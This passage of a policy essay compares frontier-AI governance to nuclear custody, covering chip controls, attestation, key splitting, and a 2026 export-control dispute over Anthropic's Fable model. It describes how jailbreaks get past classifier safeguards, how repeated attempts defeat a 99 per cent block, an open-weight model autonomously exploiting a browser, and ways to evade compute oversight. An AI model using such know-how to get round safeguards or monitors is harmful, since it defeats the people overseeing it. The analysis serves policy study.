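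5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000

Running the finished model mainly requires enough memory to hold its weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one terabyte of weights needs at least 13 chips. Two standard eight-chip servers would hold one copy and leave 280 gigabytes of working memory. Those 16 chips are about 1/9,000 of the number used for training.

Those sixteen chips can do a surprising amount. Assume one byte per weight, so that the file contains a trillion weights, and assume that the model uses half of them for each token. At two operations per weight, a token takes 10¹² operations. Running a model uses chips less efficiently than training does, so say they manage only a tenth of their peak speed:

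16 × 0.1 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹² = 1,600 tokens a second

That comes to about 138,000 thousand-token answers a day, or enough for 32 agents each producing 50 tokens a second without a break.

The table applies the same calculations to other activities. The electricity figures assume the same power per unit of compute as Colossus 2 and leave out cooling.

| Activity | H100s needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
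| Train the model in 100 days | 145,000 | 122 megawatts |
| Serve 100 million answers a day | 11,600 | 9.8 megawatts |
| Fine-tune the model for 100 days, with 1 per cent of the training compute | 1,450 | 1.2 megawatts |
| Run 800 agents at once | 400 | 340 kilowatts |
| Run one copy | 16 | 14 kilowatts |

A custodian who held every large site could prevent the training run, because 145,000 chips in one place are hard to hide or replace. The custodian could also close a mass-market service, or at least make it much smaller. Chip custody would do far less against a criminal group that already has the weights, because the group could run them on fourteen kilowatts, which is about what five or six electric kettles use and too little for a satellite to detect.

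Such a group could easily get the chips. If a government seized all 86 sites in Epoch AI's database, more than half of the world's compute would remain outside its control. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 alone, about 11 million would remain, enough to run 700,000 copies of the example model. The chips known to have been smuggled could by themselves run more than 18,000 copies.

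Small amounts of compute can already do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 attacked recent versions of the Firefox web browser in an isolated test environment. The model identified flaws by studying published security fixes that had not yet reached users. Without human help, it then built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six versions, at about $1,000 each. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that rents sixteen chips, or two servers, for 31 hours. The same model failed against Chrome, but no plausible system of chip custody would detect a rental that small.

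Chip control can limit how widely a hostile state uses a model. An attacker with 16 chips can run 32 agents, while a government with a million chips could run two million, and a foreign army or intelligence service might want that many. This is a reason to care where the large sites are, but limiting use is a more modest aim than keeping a hostile state from getting the model.

### Where chips differ from plutonium

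Radiation detectors at ports have some chance of finding plutonium, but they can't distinguish AI chips from other electronics. To find chips, customs officers have to rely on paperwork, tip-offs and opening crates, and the Malaysian figures suggest that many crates go unopened.

Most chips also do harmless work. Meta and Google use large numbers of them to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and other owners use them for speech recognition, biology and robotics. The five largest frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The AEC's ownership of all fissile material in the United States inconvenienced some hospitals and universities, but a commission that owned all advanced chips would have to run a large part of the internet.

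There are also many more chips to track than there were bombs. The AEC counted 13 bombs in 1947. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped roughly 800,000 in a single quarter of 2026. At this scale, even small errors matter. A registry that covered all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 with 99 per cent accuracy would still lose track of 200,000, more than enough for the training run in the example. The smuggler would have to gather them in one building for that run, which would give inspectors another chance to find them, but he could leave them scattered if he only wanted to run existing models.

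Even the unit used to count chips is less reliable than a kilogram. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have a range of about a factor of two, and it converts chips to a common unit by their advertised peak speed, although real performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold, so counting operations per second would have missed more than half of that growth.

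The most serious difference is how quickly the required quantity falls. Fat Man contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Some critics of the IAEA's figures think that 1 kg is now enough for a bomb, so on their view the requirement has fallen sixfold in about eighty years. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, the same reduction takes a little over two and a half years. At that rate, the 145,000 chips required in the example would fall to about 9,000 after four years. Congress could write a bomb's worth of material into the 1946 Act and expect the rule to last, but a rule for chips would need revising almost every year. Otherwise, a site exempted as too small to matter could later train the model that the rule was meant to prevent.

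Chips are easier for a custodian to control than plutonium in one respect, because they age faster. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stolen kilogram remains dangerous indefinitely. A smuggled chip normally lasts several years, and newer chips outperform it well before it fails. A smuggler who wants to stay near the frontier must therefore keep smuggling, and risks getting caught with each shipment.

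### Registries, location checks, meters and inspectors

Several proposals would give a government some of the benefits of custody while leaving the chips with their owners. Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, sorts 20 such measures into four groups: those governments can use now, those that need engineering but no new science, those that need research, and those that are speculative. The ratings are one author's informed opinion, based on the published literature.

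A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identity and record its movements from factory to scrapyard. Ansari thinks governments could build one in the near term. Few factories make these chips, which would make it easier for officials to register each chip before it leaves. After that, the registry would depend on owners reporting truthfully, although officials could already use trade records to look for discrepancies like the Malaysian one.

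Location checks would make some lies harder. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If an owner secretly moved a chip from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 km away, the reply to a server in Singapore would take at least

2 × 4,500 ÷ 300 = 30 milliseconds

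If a chip replies quickly to a server, the chip, or at least its secret key, must be nearby, but a slow reply proves little because the network may be congested. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, which is far less than the value of the smuggled chips it might catch. The H100 already has suitable security hardware. The system shows only where a chip is, though, and an inspector still has to decide what to do when one stops responding.

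Metering is meant to show how much a chip has done. A meter inside the chip would count its operations, and an inspector could compare the total with the owner's account of its training runs. One design would scatter 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, they would take up

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

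of the total. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers added the counters to help engineers find faults, and an owner may be able to tamper with them. Nobody had built a working meter that could resist a determined owner when Ansari wrote.

The timetable for metering chips is discouraging. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have meters. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari estimates that the leverage from concentrated chip-making will erode by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and about 2036 in the optimistic case. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have no meters. They would soon be a small share of the fast-growing total, but they could still train many models for as long as they worked.

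Ansari sensibly argues that inspectors need tampering to leave evidence, as breaking an IAEA seal does. The owner of a chip has it in a private laboratory for years, so a sufficiently rich state can probably defeat any lock. A state might be able to alter a few chips by hand, but altering thousands this way would be extremely expensive. Ansari worries more about a state hiding a weakness in the design or at the factory, because every chip in the production run would have it.

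Governments can already send inspectors to data centres to count chips, read electricity meters and examine the billing records that cloud companies keep for their own purposes. Software can also help inspectors tell AI training from other work. In one set of tests it identified training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the owners of the computers were not trying to disguise what they were running. Inspectors cannot identify training from electricity use alone, since a climate simulation may draw as much power as a training run.

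A developer can also avoid gathering its chips in one place. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. One such project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results between its sites only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic to notice. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep pace with them. If it does, training may eventually move out of the large buildings that a custodian would guard.

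The measures that are ready suit a government regulating companies on its own territory, but rival states that distrust each other would need measures that are still being researched. Some designs would go further and let a chip or model run only with an outside body's approval, which is a form of use control rather than custody.

### Whether to take over the large training sites

If the United States gave a civilian commission custody of every American data centre large enough to train a frontier model, the commission would start from a strong position. The country is where 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 ended up, and it has the five largest known sites. The commission could keep the present operators on as contractors, as the AEC kept General Electric at Hanford. Unlike an inspector who arrives after a model is on sale, it would know about each new model before training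 began, could refuse a run that looked reckless, and could guard the weights from their first day.

Custody of chips would cost far more than anything the AEC faced. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of American output. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equal to about 3 per cent of American output. Much of that is private money spent in the United States, and investors would presumably spend less if they expected to lose control of the data centres. The record for computing capacity at one site has also doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so if a commission stopped building, larger sites elsewhere would soon overtake the ones it held.

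The companies also don't keep training fully separate from their other work. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve customers. A commission that took over a large site might have to run a commercial chatbot from it or close the service to millions of paying users.

Sastry and colleagues want governments to make more use of compute to govern AI, but warn that this could concentrate power. The AEC kept a weapon away from the armed forces, but it could not use the weapon itself. A commission that held every large training site would decide who may build the most capable AI, and its own government would be the obvious first user. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, requiring advance permission only where the risk justifies it, and regularly reviewing which technologies need control.

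A licensing system would give the government much of the control that custody is meant to provide. The law could require owners of large sites to register their chips, admit inspectors and report training runs in advance, and it could let a regulator forbid a run. The companies would still own the buildings and pay for them. Public ownership would add physical control if a company defied the regulator, which might matter in an emergency. But a government can also send officers to a building it does not own, provided the law allows it and the officers know which building to visit.

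## Separating possession from use

The AEC had custody of the bombs but no aircraft to drop them, so neither it nor the armed forces could use them alone. From 1950 the government divided the bomb itself in a similar way. The armed forces took casings and explosives to forward bases, and the AEC kept the nuclear capsules in the United States.

### Bombs without their cores

On 8 July 1950, two weeks after North Korea invaded the South, General Curtis LeMay of the Strategic Air Command received orders to send B-29 bombers to Britain as a show of strength. He proposed that they carry atomic bombs without their nuclear cores. According to Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988), the American ambassador called Prime Minister Clement Attlee out of a Cabinet meeting on 10 July to relay the request. When Attlee asked whether the planes would carry atomic bombs, the ambassador admitted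 that they would probably have everything but the cores. The Cabinet agreed, provided the two governments made the move look routine, and Truman approved it the next day.

The U.S. Department of Defense's custody history gives an earlier date for Truman's approval, 11 June, which Norris, Arkin and Burr repeat in a 1999 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But the history also gives the Korean War as the reason for the request, and the war began on 25 June. Dingman's date of 11 July rests on the diary of Gordon Dean, who chaired the AEC, and the schedule of Louis Johnson, the defense secretary. The history puts a similar approval for Guam twenty days after the one for Britain. Counting from 11 July gives 31 July, a day after Dingman's date for Guam, so the compilers probably wrote June for July. An appendix still doesn't quite fit this timeline, because it lists casings on Guam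 from July, but at least one of the planes carrying them was still in California in early August.

A casing with its explosives weighed several tons, whereas a fast transport plane could bring the capsules later. If war came, the steps from decision to armed aircraft would have been roughly these:

1. The president directs the AEC to deliver capsules to the armed forces.
2. AEC staff release them from storage to the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the joint military organisation for atomic weapons.
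3. A transport plane flies them to the base where the bombers and casings are waiting.
4. A special weapons unit prepares the bomb and loads it, with the capsule aboard but outside the bomb.
5. The bomber takes off, and the crew inserts the capsule on the way to the target.

The president also had to authorise the attack itself, which Truman's approval in July did not do. The AEC could obstruct an unauthorised attack only until the capsules left storage, because everyone who handled them afterwards was in the armed forces.

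The separation also made accidents less dangerous. In early August 1950, a B-29 carrying a bomb without its capsule to Guam crashed just after taking off in California. Norris and colleagues report that nearly 5,000 pounds of high explosive blew up, 19 people died, and people felt the blast 30 miles away. In November, the crew of a failing B-50 dropped a similar bomb over the St Lawrence River in Quebec. Neither bomb could have produced a nuclear explosion.

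The separation restrained the armed forces less than it appeared to, because soldiers did most of the guarding. LeMay later described a private agreement with the general who commanded Sandia Base in New Mexico. Under it, if a nuclear attack cut LeMay off from the president and Air Force headquarters, his command would take its bombs without waiting for an order. The handful of AEC employees at each storage site could hardly have stopped him.

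### How sealed weapons ended the separation

The nine capsules that Truman released in April 1951 arrived in late June on Guam, where there were already casings. By then, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, at least one AEC commissioner thought the agency's custody was "an empty concept". In June 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower let capsules go to ships and to overseas sites where the United States needed nobody else's permission, as long as no site had more capsules than casings. This put the two halves of the bomb together on those ships and bases.

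In August 1955 Eisenhower made an exception for weapons above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and kept them in AEC custody even at military bases. A civilian custodian controlled the capsules and had to approve and watch every insertion, unless the president activated an emergency transfer plan. The custodians relied mainly on military communications to hear from their own agency. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that the arrangement slowed their units, and in April 1956 Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, told the AEC's chairman that the arrangement served no real purpose.

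Eisenhower withdrew the civilians that November. An officer at each site now acted for both the AEC and the Defense Department, and kept a series of code words that senior commanders also had. If a commander declared an emergency in a message containing the current word, the officer transferred custody to the Defense Department. In peacetime the officer needed separate authorisations from the Defense Department and the AEC. Either kind of transfer could take place without anybody touching a weapon.

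Meanwhile, in the late 1950s, designers were building "sealed-pit" bombs, which kept the core inside the casing instead of in a removable capsule. Crews could use these bombs sooner, but a civilian agency could no longer hold the core while the armed forces held the rest. The change took years. Norris and colleagues think bombs with removable capsules remained politically useful in countries uneasy about nuclear weapons, and the United States kept casings without cores in Japan until 1965. But by February 1961 the AEC had custody of only about a tenth of the stockpile.

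### Locks, codes and second people

By then many American weapons were in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. American troops were supposed to guard them until the president released them, but Norris and colleagues write that West German fighter-bomber pilots on alert had virtual control of their bombs. Harold Agnew, a physicist at Los Alamos, thought a coded switch inside each weapon could solve the problem. The switch would block the arming circuits until two custodians, each knowing only part of a four-digit code, connected a decoder by cable and entered the full code.

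President John F. Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (White House, 1962) committed the government to buying such locks, which became known as permissive action links, for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces. According to Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, they are meant to stop allies, who were the original worry, as well as enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops. He quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

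A lock of this kind lets one person hold the weapon while another decides whether it will work. Two-person rules also divide control among the people who handle it. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each member of a pair must know the work well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. In the launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers had to turn keys at the same moment in switches too far apart for one person to turn both.

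These controls also had gaps. The Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles for decades and instead required several crew members to act together. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said the Air Force kept the missiles' unlock code set to eight zeros for years, though the Air Force denies it. The locks also did not restrain a president, who controlled the codes.

### Why a model's custodian can use it

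An AEC official who stole a nuclear capsule in 1950 would still have needed a casing, an assembly team and a bomber. Someone with a readable one-terabyte file of weights and two rented servers could have a frontier model answering questions the same day, without needing a separate delivery vehicle that another organisation could hold.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a bomber is probably a network connection. An agent can't break into a hospital's computers from a machine with no link to the outside, so a custodian could let one group hold the model and another control the connection. This is worth doing where the danger is hacking, but a network connection is much easier to get than a bomber, and many uses don't need one. The holder of an isolated copy can still ask it to plan a military campaign or find weaknesses in a rival's software.

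A model's custodian is also a possible user. Separating possession from use means making sure that the people who store the weights cannot run them alone.

### Weights that open only on approved chips

One way to separate possession from use is to store the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a chip that can prove what software it is running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip. Before the weights arrive, the chip computes a checksum of its software and signs it together with a random number from a key server. The server checks the signature and looks up the checksum on a list of approved programs. It also checks the random number, so that no one can reuse an old reply. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read. The chip then decrypts the weights in memory that the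 machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

Nvidia's data-centre chips have offered this kind of protection since the H100, so a government would not have to invent it. It can stop a thief who takes a drive, an administrator who tries to copy the weights from a running server, and a customer who wants to load the model into unapproved software.

Attestation is less reliable against someone who has the machine and plenty of time. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described a device, costing less than $1,000, that they attached to a server's memory to extract its attestation keys. An attacker with those keys could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. An approved program may also have a flaw that leaks the weights. And attestation identifies the running program but not the user's intent, so an authorised user can make a harmful request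 on a genuine chip.

All this protects only encrypted copies. Unlike a stolen bomb, whose lock is part of its arming circuits, a stolen copy of unencrypted weights has no lock and will run on any suitable chips, with or without attestation.

Some engineers would therefore put the lock in the chip. In one design that Ansari describes, the small security circuits proposed for metering would also check a signed licence and block essential functions without one. Another puts a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it checks everything passing between the chip and the outside world. A single enclosure is easier to protect physically, but one successful attack defeats the whole lock, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. If every suitable chip needed a licence, even a stolen readable copy would be hard to run. This would be much closer to a permissive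 action link, but Ansari lists no working prototypes, as with the meters.

### A key that takes three of five

The key server's owner could be untrustworthy. The usual remedy is to split the key so that several parties must cooperate, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method works because three points determine a parabola, while two do not.

Suppose the key is the number 42 and any three of five parties should be able to recover it. The person setting up the system picks two random numbers, here 15 and 7, and writes

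f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x²

All results are remainders after division by 97, which keeps them between 0 and 96. Each party gets the value of f at a different x.

| Party | x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | 1 | 64 |
| Cloud company | 2 | 3 |
| Regulator | 3 | 53 |
| Defence ministry | 4 | 20 |
| Developer | 5 | 1 |

The key is the value of f at zero. The laboratory, the cloud company and the regulator can recover it by calculating

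3 × 64 − 3 × 3 + 53 = 236, and 236 − 2 × 97 = 42

Any other three custodians can recover the key in the same way, using different multipliers. The laboratory and the cloud company together learn nothing about the key, because every one of the 97 possible keys matches some value of the regulator's share. If the key were 10, the regulator's share would be 21; if it were 11, the share would be 22, and so on. Dividing a four-digit code into two halves is less secure, because a custodian who knows two of the digits has only 100 combinations left to try instead of 10,000. A real key would have about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

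The three-of-five rule also works when one or two parties are absent. If each party is unavailable a tenth of the time, independently of the others, at least three can act 99 per cent of the time. Requiring all five would reduce that to 59 per cent. If a thief has a 5 per cent chance of stealing any given share, the chance of stealing three or more is about 0.12 per cent.

Split control is a mature technology. For example, unlocking the device that holds the master key of the internet's domain name system takes at least three of seven officers. Applying split control to a frontier model raises two problems that better mathematics will not solve. The first is that the calculation assumes the parties are independent, but the laboratory, the regulator and the defence ministry in the table may all answer to the same head of government, who could then assemble the key by ordering all three to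 cooperate.

The other problem arises once the parties agree to decrypt the model. The machine that combines the shares has the whole key, and the machine that uses the key has readable weights. It is sensible to have an attested chip do both jobs, but the parties then depend on that chip. If it leaks the key, they can encrypt the model again with a new key and issue new shares, but the old key will still open any copy encrypted with it. If it leaks the weights, anyone who obtains them can use the model without a key.

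A custodian might instead divide the model, which is closer to storing a bomb's plutonium capsule apart from its casing. One organisation could hold the first half of the layers and another the rest, passing intermediate results between them for each token. This is technically plausible, since developers already spread large models over many chips, although the distance would slow the answers. But while an Air Force base with only a casing could not make the missing plutonium, either organisation could probably use the results that pass through its own machines to train a replacement for the missing half, at much less cost than training the whole model.

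### Two approvals for retraining or a large run

The 1956 peacetime rule, which required both the AEC and the Defense Department to authorise a transfer, could be a model for retraining decisions. One body could approve the purpose and another the safety evidence, and the key server would release the weights for retraining only after both had signed.

In 2026 the working examples of this separation are mostly inside companies. The security measures Anthropic announced in May 2025, for instance, included two-person authorisation for access to its model weights. Such a rule can stop a bribed or hasty engineer. It is much less useful when both people report to a manager who wants the work done, or when they approve so many requests that they stop reading them. An outside approver would be more independent but slower, and would need enough expertise to understand the request.

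A licence in the chip could enforce the decision by allowing a limited amount of computation. A model that uses 10¹² operations per token and serves 100 million thousand-token answers a day needs 10²³ operations a day, or about 3.7 × 10²⁵ a year. Training a new frontier model at 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take nearly fourteen times that annual allowance, so the chips would stop long before it finished. But fine-tuning the existing model with 1 per cent of the training compute would take 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as 50 days of ordinary service, and an operator could hide it by serving fewer customers. A computing allowance can therefore enforce approval for a very large training run, but enforcing approval for retraining also requires control over the software.

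An emergency may leave no time for a second approval, so the atomic programme let a commander's message with the right code word replace the two peacetime authorisations. A similar exception for models would need a narrow definition of an emergency, or people would use it whenever the ordinary procedure was inconvenient.

Someone who has a readable copy can ignore all these approvals, since the copy can be retrained on other machines.

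### Whether coded locks are the better precedent

The case for preferring coded locks to custody is strong. Custody worked while the United States had a few bombs in a few storehouses. Kennedy adopted locks after the armed forces had spread complete weapons across many bases and handed some of the daily control to allies. Frontier models are much more like these dispersed weapons, because their developers rent other companies' data centres and sell access to customers who need it immediately. A lock also leaves the model where it is useful, and the people who control the lock don't need to own the data centre.

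Modern encryption is also much harder to break than the first atomic locks. A thief who stole a weapon with a four-digit code and could keep guessing would need at most 10,000 attempts, whereas trying every 256-bit key is infeasible. If a government sends a model to an army base with attested hardware and keeps control of the key, a captured server that has lost power may be useless to an enemy, which is protection an inventory could not provide.

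The argument against relying on locks is that locks on weapons never replaced custody. A locked bomb still had guards and a fence, and somebody still counted it. A thief who got past the guards had one locked bomb and could not make more from it, but a single mistake with a model can lead to a thousand unlocked copies. People who rely on locks therefore still have to guard every place where the weights are readable.

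A nuclear weapon is also easier to keep locked than a model. Its permissive action link can stay locked for the weapon's whole life, and if a president ever orders it unlocked, the weapon is used soon afterwards. A commercial model has to be running whenever customers want answers, so its readable weights stay in the memory of many machines for months.

On balance, coded locks are the better precedent for an encrypted model that runs on a known customer's approved hardware. They show how someone can hold a thing without having authority to use it, as a cloud company or an army base does. They are no help with weights that a developer has published, and not much help in deciding what a paying customer may do. A president who released the code for a bomb was approving one attack, whereas a company that unlocks its model may answer 100 million requests within a day using the same key.

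## Controlling access to a model already on sale

The 1946 Act gave the AEC title to all fissile material and promised compensation to those who had to give theirs up. American companies therefore could not sell any. Congress did not allow private ownership until 1964, and even then owners needed a licence. So when the AEC refused somebody plutonium, it was never taking back something that person had bought.

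A frontier model is private property at first, and its owner hopes to sell it to as many people as possible. By June 2026 investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company had filed confidentially to go public (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its models are most of what it has to sell. A government that took ownership of them on the terms of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have to decide what to tell existing customers, and it could owe shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars.

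The United States did not try to own Anthropic's best model that June. It tried to control who could use it.

### One model sold under two sets of rules

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its models to defend computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version.

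Fable's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Somebody who asks Fable for help with a spreadsheet gets an answer from the full model. If a classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers it instead.

Sorting requests this way is difficult because finding a flaw in a program is the same work whether the person asking wants to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic therefore set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Customers complained, but the extra blocking is meant to limit the harm from jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak often unlocks only one narrow kind of request, so if the classifiers block much more than the dangerous tasks, most jailbreaks should unlock only something harmless.

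The same weights can be a consumer product for one customer and a restricted capability for another. Anthropic can probably turn Fable into Mythos by doing little more than switching off some filters on its own servers, whereas making bomb material from power-station uranium requires an enrichment plant.

### The eighteen-day shutdown

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including those it employed, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. According to a customer's lawsuit cited in Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but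 kept its older models available.

An internet address indicates roughly where a user is, but not the user's citizenship. A French engineer in San Francisco may be a foreign national under the rules, while an American on holiday in Paris is not. Suppose 6 million of a model's users are foreign nationals, and a quick check of addresses and payment cards catches 99 per cent of them. That would leave 60,000 foreign nationals with access, and each one's access might count as an unlicensed export. Checking passports would be more accurate, but nobody can check millions of them in one evening.

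The rule about employees could also have delayed a repair, since it might have barred some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) claims that such a ban locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own best models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born. This is an overstatement, because the rules do not count citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other.

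David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. In his account, as Rozenshtein reports it, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computers. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks says it refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and called the export control a reluctant last resort.

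Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, complains that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. After studying Amazon's report for two weeks, Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable had also demonstrated how to exploit one of the flaws, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5.

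Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had a strong incentive to find the problem minor. But Amazon and the government both knew what was in the report and could repeat the tests, so a false claim would have been risky. Anthropic's account of the technical question is more convincing. It is harder to judge whether the company refused to act. Anthropic did not mention a request to fix or withdraw Fable in its 12 June statement, and if officials did make one, the letter was less abrupt than it looked to outsiders.

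Some observers suspected the government of acting on a grudge, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate matter. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. That is consistent with a grudge, but also with an administration reacting to a warning about one model.

### How Fable came back

The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter that day did not mention any change for Fable. For four days, selected organisations could use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable remained unavailable to the public. This was understandable, because officials had a list of the organisations that would get Mythos, but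 for Fable they had to trust the classifiers, and they had just seen a report of somebody bypassing them.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also made Fable wrongly block ordinary programming requests more often.

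A 99 per cent block is weaker than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 69 attempts would be

1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 50%

The block therefore depends on someone noticing the earlier attempts. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect and study jailbreaks. It says the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

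Anthropic also promised that if a future model materially advances abilities that matter to national security, designated officials will get early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both before a broad release. It also agreed to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to provide staff time and computing power for joint research. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions after the company agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

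One proposal dealt directly with what had gone wrong. On 12 June the two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn the result into an attack?
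- How easily can somebody else find or obtain the technique?

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first question. With a shared scale, the two sides could still have disagreed, but they would have been arguing about the same thing. The companies drafting the scale sell or host the models it would be used to judge, so a government would be unwise to adopt it without setting some of the thresholds itself.

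### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. For example, if an American firm shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in Texas, it has exported them to India under these rules.

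BIS can impose a new licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without the usual public notice and comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. There was no precedent for a letter that covered every foreigner in the world.

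Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been trying to control. The first is the weights, which fit most easily into the law because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on the weights would reach only foreign employees who could read the file. The second is the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped somebody build a hacking tool might qualify. The third is any use of the running model. The government's case is weakest here, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House of Representatives in January 2026, would extend them to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not already cover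 it.

Rozenshtein concludes that the authority was plausible, but that a ban on all foreign use would need facts showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers. He wrote this on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which did little to support the government's case.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to everyone who was not American. It did not explain which uses it had in mind. Commerce also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

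The essay's main argument concerns the word "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one, because it reveals nothing. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. If that is not a release, the department had no power under the deemed-export rule to restrict foreigners living in the United States.

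Commerce could reply that answers do reveal the model, because a competitor can train its own model on them. The essay responds by comparing those answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it.

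This analogy is weaker than the rest of the essay, because distillation is already routine. But distillation takes millions of answers. The 10 billion tokens in the earlier example would fill 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, so any one answer contains about a ten-millionth of the material. A rule against collecting answers on that scale would make sense, but it doesn't make sense to treat one question from a student about French verbs as a release of the model.

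The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have qualified for an exception for widely disseminated software. A lawyer can argue both points, but they are in tension because if using Fable does not release the model, selling its use to millions of people has not disseminated the model either.

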